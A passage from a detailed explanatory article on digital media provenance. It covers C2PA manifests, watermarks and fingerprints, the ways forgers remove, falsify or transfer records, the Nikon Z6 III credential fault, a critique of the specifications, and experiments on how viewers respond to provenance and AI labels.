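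Somebody therefore has to look at the candidates, which means storing a viewable copy of each picture. Ten billion 64-bit fingerprints fill only 80 gigabytes, but 20-kilobyte thumbnails of the same pictures would take 200 terabytes. A video needs fingerprints for many frames and for the soundtrack. Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints as a route to high-confidence validation.

### When a recovered record deserves high confidence

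In a January 2026 Microsoft report, Young and colleagues analyse what a checker should conclude when a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint give different answers. They assume favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the file in a secure cloud service, uses all three methods, and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to the manifest.

They distinguish three results for the manifest: present with a matching hash, present with a mismatch, or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint have five results each, such as a readable watermark whose manifest is missing from the store. Of the 75 combinations on paper, Young and colleagues list 60 that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 justify high confidence, and all 20 come down to two situations:

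- The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid, and the hash matches.
- The file has lost its manifest, but the watermark leads to a stored one whose hash matches the file.

Full confidence depends on an exact match with the hard binding. A watermark can therefore restore it when software has removed only the manifest, because the hash doesn't cover that part of the file. If a social network has also recompressed the picture, the hash won't match, and the result falls into the low-confidence group.

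Young and colleagues advise against showing low-confidence results to the public. This cautious rule would often hide a social media photograph's accurate edit history because the website had compressed the image. A site could avoid this by signing a manifest for its own compressed copy, which Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore.

Even with high confidence, a match doesn't guarantee every byte of a file, because the hard binding doesn't cover an "exclusion range" of bits, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses. Young and colleagues also rule out high confidence for records signed by a conventional offline camera, unless its hardware includes a secure area for the key.

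### Who keeps the stored manifests

The Microsoft analysis assumes that the signer runs the manifest store. That suits an AI company, whose servers are already involved whenever somebody makes a picture. A freelance photographer would need a newspaper, a camera maker or a software company to run the store. Young and colleagues list manifest stores as a subject for further research, including whether to gather many organisations' stores in one place or decentralise them.

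A single store would be easy to search, but its failure would affect everyone, and its operator could see which pictures people were checking. With separate stores, a reader's software has to know which store to check for each watermark.

If a company closes its manifest store, the watermark stays in the picture but its identifier no longer leads to a manifest. An archive could prevent this loss by copying the manifests, and the record of which identifier belongs to each, before the store closes. Because each manifest carries its own signature, readers could check the copy without trusting the archive.

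If someone removes a car from the published flood photograph and the watermark survives, the store still returns the newspaper's genuine manifest, which doesn't mention the car. The hash no longer matches, but simple compression would also cause a mismatch, so the hash doesn't show whether the photograph was edited or only compressed. A thumbnail of the published version would show that the car had been removed, but perhaps not a smaller change, such as a different number on a house.

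### Which details disappear first

The most detailed parts of the record are usually lost first, because they exist only in the manifest. The table shows the flood photograph as it loses its safeguards one by one.

| State of the copy | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|
| Original file | All recorded edits, regions and earlier files, and that the picture hasn't changed since signing |
| Manifest stripped, picture data unchanged, watermark and store working | The same |
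| Picture recompressed, watermark and store working | The same list, but not whether somebody edited the picture afterwards |
| Picture recompressed, store closed | At most whose system added the watermark |
| Watermark unreadable too | Nothing, unless a fingerprint finds a stored record |

In the fourth row, the result depends on who added the mark. If the AI service that removed the tree added it, a website might label the whole photograph "AI-generated", and the list of edits that would correct this impression is gone.

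A platform can't fix this by treating every file without a manifest as suspect. Susser and colleagues point out that this would work only if all content, synthetic or not, carried provenance data and hosting sites preserved it.

Young and colleagues report that from January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will also require large platforms to retain standard-compliant "system provenance data" and digital signatures, as far as technically feasible. Fewer manifests should then be stripped, but Young and colleagues don't mention edit lists or regions when they describe this requirement. They separately ask platforms to let users download the complete manifest, including where the edits were made, even if the feed shows only a short label.

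## What can a forger do to a detailed record?

A platform that drops a manifest usually does so because nobody wrote the code to keep it. A forger acts on purpose, and can attack a detailed record in five ways:

- *Removal*: the forger deletes the manifest, the watermark or both.
- *Omission*: the forger signs a manifest that leaves out an awkward fact, such as a generative edit.
- *False statement*: the forger signs a manifest with an untrue entry.
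- *Misuse of a trusted key*: the forger gets a camera or program that checkers trust to sign something untrue.
- *Transfer*: the forger copies a mark onto another file, so that software finds the wrong record.

### Deleting the whole record

Suppose a forger wants readers to believe that the newspaper's flood photograph is untouched, and the entry about the tree is the only evidence that it isn't. C2PA's rules don't let anyone delete that entry alone, but the forger can delete the entire manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard doesn't protect against this. But deleting the manifest also removes the camera's signature, the thumbnail and the time of capture, which were the best reasons to believe the picture.

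Removing the manifest does little to expose a forger as long as most genuine pictures have no manifest either. A watermark that links to a stored manifest makes the manifest harder to remove, but Young and colleagues reported in January 2026 that recent methods remove state-of-the-art watermarks almost perfectly, with little loss of image or sound quality. Nemecek and colleagues also cite attacks that copied watermarks from open-source tools onto other pictures. Young and colleagues expect manifest recovery to work against hobbyists, but they expect attackers with a state's resources to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

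A forger can also leave the record intact and keep people from reading it. Young and colleagues describe attackers who overload a checking service before a disinformation campaign, so that nobody can look up a picture while it spreads.

If a picture has neither a manifest nor a watermark, checkers can still use software that looks for traces of generation in the pixels. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, and attacks have reduced the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Generated patches inside real photographs are harder to detect than wholly synthetic pictures, so a small edit like removing the tree is among the hardest to detect once the record is gone.

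### The Integrity Clash experiment

Many forgers would rather keep a signed record and omit the part about AI. Nemecek and colleagues tested this in March 2026. They call a picture an "Integrity Clash" when its valid manifest presents it as human work but its watermark identifies it as AI output.

The researchers signed copies of the 500 watermarked pictures from the previous section with two kinds of manifest. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and carried 256-bit Pixel Seal watermarks. The honest manifest had a "created" action, the source type for fully generated media and the model's name. The misleading one had an "edited" action and the program name "PhotoEditor/2.0", with no source type.

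The researchers uploaded three versions of one picture to the public Content Credentials checking page. For the version without a manifest, the page found no credential. For the version with the honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated and named the model. For the version with the misleading manifest, it showed the picture as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The page reads only the manifest, so it could not detect the watermark.

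Nemecek and colleagues then tried a joint check, which compares the manifest with the watermark detector's result. It reports a contradiction if the manifest is valid and doesn't disclose AI use but the detector finds a watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

| Test images | Number | Manifest | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 500 | None | No signal |
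| Watermarked | 500 | None | AI mark without a record |
| Watermarked | 500 | Honest | Mark and record agree |
| Watermarked | 500 | Misleading | Contradiction |
| Watermarked, then compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot | 1,500 | Misleading | Contradiction |

The margin was wide. The detector needed 75% of the bits to match, and even the worst of the altered copies had about 90%.

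### How much the perfect score proves

The manifests were easy to read because they came from two fixed templates, so the result depended almost entirely on the watermark. There were no misses among 500 different pictures, so the true miss rate for any one kind of alteration is probably below 0.6% (3 divided by 500, a standard rule for 95% confidence). That is a good result for Pixel Seal, but Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that other watermarks may do worse.

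The experiment provides much weaker evidence about false alarms. The check can report a contradiction only if a file has a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI. The 1,500 images in the first three groups had either no manifest or one that disclosed AI, so the check could not have wrongly flagged any of them, whatever the watermark detector found. Nemecek and colleagues did not include the images that could have caused false alarms, which are ordinary photographs with valid manifests and no watermark.

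Photographs with honestly recorded AI edits are a more serious problem. As described, the check tests for only one source type, the code for fully generated media. Suppose the newspaper removes the tree with an AI service that watermarks its whole output, then records the edit with the composite code, as C2PA recommends. The check would find an AI watermark without the code for fully generated media, and would classify the photograph as an "authenticated fake". Developers could fix this by accepting any generative source type anywhere in the picture's history.

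A newsroom would also need working detectors for many companies' watermarks, and some companies offer none to the public. If the forger has removed the watermark, or used a model that never adds one, there is no watermark to compare with the manifest. Nemecek and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a clash between the two, because only the misleading manifest remains.

Finally, they altered the pictures before signing them. Recompression after signing would break the hard binding, and the check would find only the watermark. The joint check is therefore most useful where files arrive intact, such as at a picture desk that receives originals by email. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would catch the omission before the file is signed, but every signing program would need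 other companies' detectors.

### Would the misleading manifest pass today?

The researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, and the checking page warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They are probably right, but they didn't test this. C2PA (2025) ties recognition to its conformance programme, which governs the official trust list. In a blog post answering critics of the standard, Sean Goedecke says that the list has only 26 certificates and that validators must check signers against it. To get past this check, a forger needs a product with a recognised certificate that will sign the misleading record.

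The misleading template also lacks the "created" or "opened" action that C2PA requires in its July 2026 white paper. The rule predates the experiment, as it was already in C2PA version 2.2, from May 2025. The checking page nevertheless displayed the picture without reporting a problem. The published template may be abridged, the signing software may have added the missing entry, or the page may not have enforced the rule.

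The specification may be partly responsible. Version 2.3 (C2PA, 2026) requires validators to check that one of the two actions, "created" or "opened", is present. Unlike the neighbouring rules on hard bindings and parent files, this rule does not require validators to reject a manifest that fails the check, and it does not name an error code to return. The experiment's manifest is defective under the written rules, but a validator could still accept it.

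A dishonest signer could fill in the missing entry falsely, writing "created" with the source type for a camera capture. A careful reader might still notice that the signer makes photo-editing software, not cameras.

An "opened" entry leaves more room for deception, because everything in the record can be true. Suppose someone opens a generated picture that has no manifest, adjusts the colours by hand and exports it with an accurate list of those adjustments. The signer can leave the parent's optional source type blank. A hurried reader would take the result for a retouched photograph, though a careful one would see that the history ends at a file of unknown origin. Verification pages could help by displaying "origin unknown" as prominently as the list of edits.

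C2PA does prevent a later signer from overruling a file's existing history while still citing it. If a record links a parent file to the parent's own manifest, validators treat any source type the signer adds to that parent as an error.

The honest and misleading manifest templates in Nemecek and colleagues' study differ in the action and the program's name, as well as in the missing field that the paper describes as the only difference. The 500 pictures in the main misleading group were marked "edited", although nobody had edited them before signing. That entry was false and also covered for the omission, so requiring a source type for every action would not have been enough.

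Young and colleagues list further weak points. Someone can copy generated pixels into a picture without the editing program recording the edit as generative. A forger can also paste the "Cr" icon onto a picture that has no credential, though a viewer can discover this by trying to open the credential.

### Making a real photograph look synthetic

In a reversal attack, a forger makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Young and colleagues describe one that relies entirely on true statements. For example, an official who doesn't want people to believe the flood happened could put the genuine photograph through an AI editing tool and change something trivial, such as a patch of sky. The tool would accurately record that a generative model altered the picture, and add its watermark. The official could then share the new version as evidence that the flood was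 fabricated.

If a website reads only the watermark, or reduces the manifest to an AI flag, it will support the official's story. Young and colleagues recommend that checking pages show the region of each edit and, where possible, thumbnails of the files used to make the picture. A viewer could then see a small rectangle in the sky beside a thumbnail of the same flooded street, and judge that the edit didn't matter. The strongest practical argument for detailed records is that an AI flag alone helps the attacker.

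An attacker can still choose an editing tool that records neither edited regions nor thumbnails. Many generative editors also rebuild the whole picture, so an accurate record would have to mark all of it as changed. The thumbnail would help even then, since a viewer could see that the scene was the same.

The attacker also controls how the altered version spreads, and can recompress it so that it gives only a low-confidence result. Young and colleagues would not show such a result to the public. Their rule prevents a misleading "AI" label, but it also hides the rectangle that would expose the trick.

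In another version of the attack, which doesn't require editing the original, the attacker gives a real photograph to an image generator, asks for a similar picture, and publishes the output. A detector correctly identifies the output as synthetic, and the attacker uses that result to discredit the original. Young and colleagues conclude that only a digital signature on the original reliably protects against claims that a real picture is fake. They also suggest that photographers could one day keep their manifests in a shared system of stores, where anyone could find the original record and see when it was signed.

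To pass off a synthetic picture as authentic, a forger needs a convincing signer. In Young and colleagues' example, the attacker removes the manifest and watermark from a generated picture and signs it as a camera capture with a stolen certificate. If the certificate's owner has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date, the checking page can show a warning. Otherwise, even a thorough validator will display the false record as genuine.

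### The Nikon Z6 III

Something close to this happened in 2025, without any theft. On 27 August, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera write content credentials. Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that a fault in the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he first got a credential for a picture from a camera without the feature, and later for an AI-generated picture of a pug in the pilot's seat of an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

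Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, but this only kept new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate.

Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, and that credentials on the pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the decision. Nikon was right to do this, since nobody could tell from the signature which pictures were genuine. But honest photographers among the first customers also lost their proof.

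Revocation works only if the reader's software checks for it. According to PetaPixel, checking tools did not do this by default, although C2PA's open-source software included the code for it. When Horshack switched the check on, his forged pictures failed verification. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Nikon could not fix this, because other organisations run the sites and write the software.

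More detail in the record would not have exposed the pug image as fake. Because the camera itself had signed the record, the camera model, time and source type could all have been present and correctly formed.

### The April 2026 critique of the specifications

In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor, used the Nikon pictures as evidence in a broader critique of C2PA, and concluded that the standard does not meet its own security goals. C2PA claims that validators can detect tampering with a credential and with the parts of a file that the hash covers. The researchers consider three more goals essential: validators should agree on the time of signing, agree with one another, and detect a change to any bit of the file.

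Their findings affect several details that readers might rely on:

- *Signer*: validators don't have to check for revoked certificates. The researchers date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking page still reported the signature on a forged Nikon picture as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- *Time of signing*: nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted time-stamp, so someone can replace the stamp without breaking the signature. Validators then display the new date without a warning.
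- *Location*: Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash leaves out. The researchers changed the position, and a validator displayed the false one.

The problem with time-stamps also weakens the defence against reversal attacks. A time-stamp service normally certifies the current time, so replacing a file's time-stamp would make the file look newer than it is. A photographer's original could then appear newer than the altered copy that someone is using to discredit it. A dated copy of the original in an independent archive would settle which file came first.

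C2PA requires a validator that finds a revoked certificate to reject the claim. The weakness is that the check is optional, a choice C2PA made to protect privacy. In the permitted check, the reader's software asks an online service about one particular certificate, which can reveal what the reader is looking at. The critique proposes downloadable lists of all revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the specification forbids them.

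Honest records can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than the time between those two checks.

The full study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (revised in June 2026), analyses version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, according to its abstract. The results therefore show that serious faults exist, but not how common they are across all products. The shorter summary extends the criticism to version 2.4. The researchers credit the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 with adopting some of their suggestions, but write that version 2.4 addresses none of their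 concerns.

No public reply from C2PA is known. Goedecke's post responds to earlier criticism by Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, who co-wrote the study. Goedecke argues that, apart from physical attacks on cameras, the design is fairly robust because validators must trace each certificate to the trust list. That requirement works well against self-signed certificates, like those in the Integrity Clash experiment, but it doesn't help when a trusted signer makes a mistake and validators never learn that the issuer has withdrawn the certificate.

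The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The advice seems sound for legal evidence, where a false date could decide a case. A newspaper takes a much smaller risk if it uses credentials as one check among several and tests for revocation itself.

### Security levels for signers

The coalition tries to address untrustworthy signers by grading them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels for products that write credentials. The level indicates how confident a checker can be that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. Applicants must document how they generate and store keys and guard against misuse. The issuer writes the level into the signing certificate, so software can read it without consulting the company. A particular copy of a product can have a lower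 level than the product's maximum.

SSL.com, which issues certificates, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that level 2 requires stricter controls than level 1. Applicants for higher levels often have to keep their keys in special hardware.

Hardware solves only part of the problem. Young and colleagues note that the owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, including the one that assembles the manifest. Security chips can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but they do little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has bypassed the system's protections and can certify that the signing program is unmodified. Signing is safest in a well-run data centre, but that arrangement is more practical for AI companies than for photographers.

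A higher level might not have prevented the Nikon case, because Horshack used a fault in the camera's own software rather than a stolen key. Reviewers could have found the fault only by testing the camera, but according to the April critique, certification depends largely on applicants' self-reports, with no examination of source code or of how the product works.

Readers also need to see the level for it to help them. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that there was no guidance yet on how levels should affect what people see, and warned that platforms might handle them differently. If a website shows the same icon for both levels, a reader can't tell whether a record was signed by a phone with a protected key or by a laptop program whose owner can make it sign anything.

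### A genuine record on the wrong picture

Software that recovers a manifest through a watermark treats the watermark as belonging to the picture. If a forger moves the watermark from the flood photograph to a fabricated riot scene, the detector finds a valid identifier and the store returns the newspaper's manifest. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the manifest. The hash doesn't match the riot scene, but it wouldn't match an honest recompressed copy of the flood photograph either.

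Detail helps the reader notice when a forger has attached a record to the wrong picture. A record that contained only "captured by a camera" would fit any picture. The newspaper's manifest has a thumbnail of a flooded street and an entry about a tree near the right-hand edge, so anyone who opens it alongside a different picture will see that something is wrong. The forger would need a record that happened to suit the false picture, such as one for another photograph of the same street.

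Software can also compare a picture's fingerprint with its watermark, as Young and colleagues suggest. If the fingerprint doesn't match the picture that the watermark leads to, a person should look at both. Fingerprints can be abused in a similar way, because an attacker can make a picture whose fingerprint matches another picture's.

A forger could instead transfer an AI company's mark to a real photograph, which would be another reversal attack. A bare system mark has no thumbnail to contradict it, so the photographer would need a signed original to prove the picture was authentic.

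### What a forger can change, and what would expose it

The table covers a forger who can sign with some certificate but has not stolen anyone else's key. "Erase" means deleting the item from a manifest that someone else signed.

| Item | Falsify | Omit | Erase | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry and its source type | Yes, in a new manifest | Against the rules, but some validators may accept it | No | A surviving AI watermark, or an earlier manifest for the same picture |
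| List of edits | Yes | Yes | No | Comparison with the camera's original, or a demand for a proof of the edits |
| Region of an edit | Yes, by marking too small an area | Yes | No | Differences from the original outside the marked area |
| Thumbnail of an earlier file | Yes, in a new manifest | Yes | Yes, but the deletion leaves a trace | The camera's own thumbnail, or an older copy in a manifest store |
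| Location | Yes, if the device leaves it outside the hash | Yes | Yes, but deleting a signed entry leaves a trace | Landmarks in the picture, or an older copy of the file |
| Time of signing | Yes, by replacing the time-stamp | Yes | Yes | A dated copy in an independent archive |
| Signer | Not without the key, though a similar name may fool readers | No | No | The trust list and a check for revoked certificates |
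| Hard binding | Not without signing again | No | No | Ordinary validation |
| Watermark identifier | Yes, by transferring a mark | Yes | Yes, by removing the mark | The thumbnail in the manifest it leads to, or a fingerprint |
| Whole manifest | Yes, by replacing it with a new one | Yes | Yes | A watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored copy |

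## Do viewers judge better when they see the detail?

A thumbnail of the flooded street exposes a forged riot scene only if somebody opens the record and compares the two pictures. Researchers have tested provenance displays and AI labels on thousands of people, but most of the studies measured trust. A good display should raise trust in an honest picture and lower it in a deceptive one, so higher trust is not always an improvement.

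### From a small icon to the full record

C2PA's user experience guidance recommends showing a content credential at four levels:

- *Level 1* is an icon or a few words. It shows that the file has a credential and whether the credential passed validation.
- *Level 2* is a short summary with the signer, the trusted time-stamp if there is one, and how the file began.
- *Level 3* is the full history, including the edits and the earlier files.
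- *Level 4* is a separate tool that displays all the technical data, for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers.

Someone looking at the flood photograph would therefore normally have to go past the icon and the summary to learn about the missing tree. The guidance recommends highlighting the changed area, because the word "cropped" doesn't show whether the crop altered the meaning. For video, it suggests a heat map along the timeline.

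C2PA also considers "Made with AI" too vague. Meta dropped that wording in 2024. C2PA discourages "AI-edited" and "AI-enhanced" as well, unless the display adds verifiable context about how AI affected the content. The EU's "modified" icon doesn't give that context on its own.

In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and the places where edits occurred. They support this advice with mock-ups and attack scenarios, and leave it to later work to study how viewers respond.

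### Showing people the edit history

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, November 2026), the newest experiment, comes closest to putting an edit history into a social media feed. It asked 15 American social media users to look at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran: three with generated images, three with images partly altered with AI, and three with unaltered images. Where a creator had disclosed the use of AI, viewers could open a record of the technique and its purpose, and sometimes the source image and prompts. They could also switch on a mode that blurred the AI-made areas and printed the creator's explanation over them.

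On a five-point scale, viewers gave an unaltered example an average credibility of 4.27, a partly altered one 2.33 and a fully generated one 1.53. Fourteen of the 15 said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. But no comparison group saw the same posts without the records, and the images differed in subject as well as in AI use, so something other than the display may explain the ratings. Viewers also had a checklist with instructions to open the records, which people don't have when they scroll.

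LeeYouk's most useful result is that viewers could approve of a disclosure without trusting the picture, which happened in 26 of 135 ratings. For example, a declared AI image of a world leader scored 3.53 out of 5 for comfort with the disclosure but 1.73 for trust in the image's authenticity.

Fifteen creators also tested the system by filling in the records, and did so inconsistently. Given a wholly generated picture of an airstrike, six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made, three marked part of it and six marked nothing. One creator chose "audio cleanup" for three silent pictures. An editing program that automatically recorded the changed area would avoid many of these mistakes.

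*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. In autumn 2024, 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway each saw six previews of news articles with photographs. The photographs came with no credential, a logo, source details such as the date and place, or a full panel that added verification practices and a description of edits. The table shows the average rating without a credential and the change for each display, on seven-point scales.

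| Display | Trust in the news source | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3.91 | 4.06 | 3.12 |
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Readers felt much better informed and trusted the source somewhat more. The displays accounted for about 36% of the variation in each reader's ratings of clarity but only 2% of the variation in trust.

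These figures do not show that readers judged better. Every photograph was a genuine stock or editorial picture, so readers had no chance to spot a bad one. Trattner and colleagues could not verify most of the edits, so they put the same placeholder text in every edit section. Readers were therefore responding to the presence of an edit history, not its contents. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the same weakness in many label studies, because no label can contradict the item it describes if every item is human-made.

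In Trattner and colleagues' experiment, the details were on the screen. In 2025, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues tested what happens when readers have to click to see them, in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*. They gave 202 people in Britain and the United States a news site with no labels, C2PA labels, or one of two labels that graded each picture's metadata with a letter. Only 2% to 6% clicked for an explanation, depending on the label.

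All three labels raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture. When asked what the label meant, 44% of respondents chose "How trustworthy the article is". Forstner and colleagues counted "How trustworthy the image is" as a correct answer, but a valid signature doesn't show that either, so the true share of misreadings is probably higher.

Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) describes a test in which 60% of 2,032 people did not notice a new provenance icon and 28% identified it. Once they knew about it, 79% understood that it offered more information. 81% thought the panel behind the icon would make it easier to tell real from fake, but the test did not check whether it did. Most of the six people interviewed separately thought camera details were unnecessary, but all of them wanted the time or place, mainly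 to know whether a picture was old.

How much detail helps is still uncertain. In a BBC study summarised by Media Cluster Norway, a medium amount of information helped, but a high amount did not increase trust further. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* also reports this levelling off. Trattner and colleagues, however, found the highest trust with the fullest panel in all three countries. The two teams may have drawn the line between "medium" and "high" differently.

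*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that did include deceptive pictures. In it, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated the pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rated the same feed again with C2PA-style information added. The information often lowered trust and made people doubt deceptive media, as a good display should. But according to Trattner and colleagues, it also lowered trust in credible sources. Their own larger experiment can't show whether that problem remains, because it had no deceptive pictures.

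### An "AI-generated" label on true and false claims

There is better evidence on how short labels affect judgement. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025, presented April 2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every generated image. The last group saw the same label, but it was on the wrong images a third of the time. Participants answered yes or no when asked if they believed each claim.

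| Claim | Generated image, usually labelled | Human-made image, usually unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| False | Correct more often than without labels | Correct less often |
| True | Correct less often | No clear difference |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. This helped a little with false claims that had generated images, which participants judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But they also doubted true claims with labelled images, and they believed more false claims that came with real photographs.

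To combine these effects, the researchers used a measure of how well each person could tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards "true" or "false", these scores correspond to roughly 59% and 58% correct answers. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels did not make people better judges overall.

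Höltervennhoff and colleagues found too few real posts that paired a true claim with a generated image, so they took images from false posts and wrote true captions for them. Some of these pairs may have seemed odd for reasons unrelated to the label.

The extra belief in unlabelled posts resembles the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the rest look checked. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. But Altay and Gilardi did not find it in 2024 when they labelled news headlines, though their labels lowered trust in headlines that were true or written by people.

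People can also become suspicious of a whole feed. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, calling a human-written Airbnb profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Real social media feeds are also mixed. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' correctly labelled group, 67% wrongly thought they had seen generated images without a label, and 49% wrongly thought some real images had one.

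Labels that address whether a post is true work differently. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ran a trial in which 6,000 adults judged ten true posts and five false ones (*Helping Users to Assess Content Online*, 2026). Some saw labels on the false posts, such as a notice that fact-checkers had flagged the information as fake. Others first took a short quiz on spotting false content. The combination of the quiz, a reminder and the fact-checkers' label worked best, raising scores on false posts by about 19% compared with the control group. No version significantly reduced accuracy on true posts.

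In Ofcom's trial, the quiz alone worked better than labels alone, even though the labels identified the false posts. But Ofcom labelled every false post, so the trial could not show what happens when fact-checkers miss one. A provenance record also can't supply a label like this, because the record's signer doesn't vouch for the caption.

### What the words suggest

In 2023, Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly linked "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead. If a newspaper labelled its photograph with the missing tree "manipulated", readers would therefore probably think it meant to mislead them. A 2021 study tested a blunter label, *This photograph has been altered*, with 2,440 people and a meter that rated whether a news photograph was authentic. Its results supported such labels, since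 people generally could not detect altered pictures unaided.

In later work summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten made people think AI had generated or edited the content, but people's trust in the label depended on its design. None of the designs changed how much people engaged with posts. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. According to LeeYouk's summary, both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them.

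For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed with a representative sample of British adults that an AI label makes the same content seem less accurate, though it had little wider effect. Altay and Gilardi plausibly suggest that this happens because readers assume AI wrote the whole text. If viewers make the same assumption about pictures, "edited with AI" should reduce the perceived accuracy of an honest photograph less than "AI-generated" does. Nobody appears to have tested this by putting the two labels on the same partly edited photograph.

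### A reader, a platform and a picture editor

People scrolling through a feed spend only a few seconds on each post and rarely open anything. They can use one or two facts, such as whether a model made the whole picture or whether the picture is three years old. The list of edits is of little use to them unless someone else summarizes it in a sentence.

A platform's software can read every field of every record, however detailed the record is. It can use the source type, the action and the size of the edited region to determine whether to show a label, put it in a menu or send the post to a moderator. This requires standard codes rather than free text. If a record is missing, software can't easily reconstruct it from the pixels. The detector in LeeYouk's system found 73% of fully generated test images but only 35% of partly edited ones.

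Platforms can also use marks to measure how much synthetic material they carry. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each person. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files, and it flags 11,000 of a million files. About 1,000 of the 11,000 are mistakes, so about 1% of the files carry the mark. This estimate is sound even if nobody knows which files were wrongly flagged, and it requires no more detail than an AI flag.

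An investigator or picture editor has reason to spend half an hour on a single file, and can use thumbnails, regions, earlier manifests and the signer's certificate. Young and colleagues would also give them the low-confidence results, which they can weigh against other sources. No experiment seems to have measured whether an edit list helps picture editors make better or faster decisions, so the argument for giving them one rests on what it contains.

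### Microsoft's advice and the evidence

The experiments support Young and colleagues' caution about weak results. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' third group, people kept relying on labels that were wrong a third of the time. A website that showed an uncertain "AI" result could therefore mislead many visitors.

However, leaving out a label also influences people. Participants were worse at rejecting false claims with generated images when some of those images had lost their labels. A website that hides its uncertain results avoids mislabelling some files but leaves more files unlabelled, and viewers may take those for genuine. Many files would go unlabelled on social networks, where recompression puts most recovered records in the low-confidence group. Young and colleagues suggest that once credentials are common, checking pages might display a message that they can't confirm a file's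 provenance. Researchers could already compare the effects of showing that message and showing nothing, using the same feed for both groups.

The rationale for showing where edits occurred is stronger than the evidence for it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (August 2026) explains how people miss small AI edits. In the experiment, 59 people judged whether AI had modified each of 60 images while a tracker followed their gaze. The edits covered 5–10% or 25–40% of the image, and the new content either suited the scene or didn't. As the title indicates, an edit can attract a viewer's gaze without the viewer recognising it as an edit. The rectangle around the tree in the flood photograph is smaller than any of these edits.

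An outline around the edited area would help people find it, but we don't know whether it would help them judge the picture. No published experiment appears to have compared an overlay with a bare label, though LeeYouk's blurred regions come closest. A proper test would show some people a bare label and others an outline, on pictures with harmless edits and pictures with serious ones, and then ask them what happened in the scene. It should also include outlines that are too small, since a dishonest signer can mark less than was changed. Viewers might trust the area outside an outline too much, just as they trusted unlabelled posts.

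### Confusion and false authority

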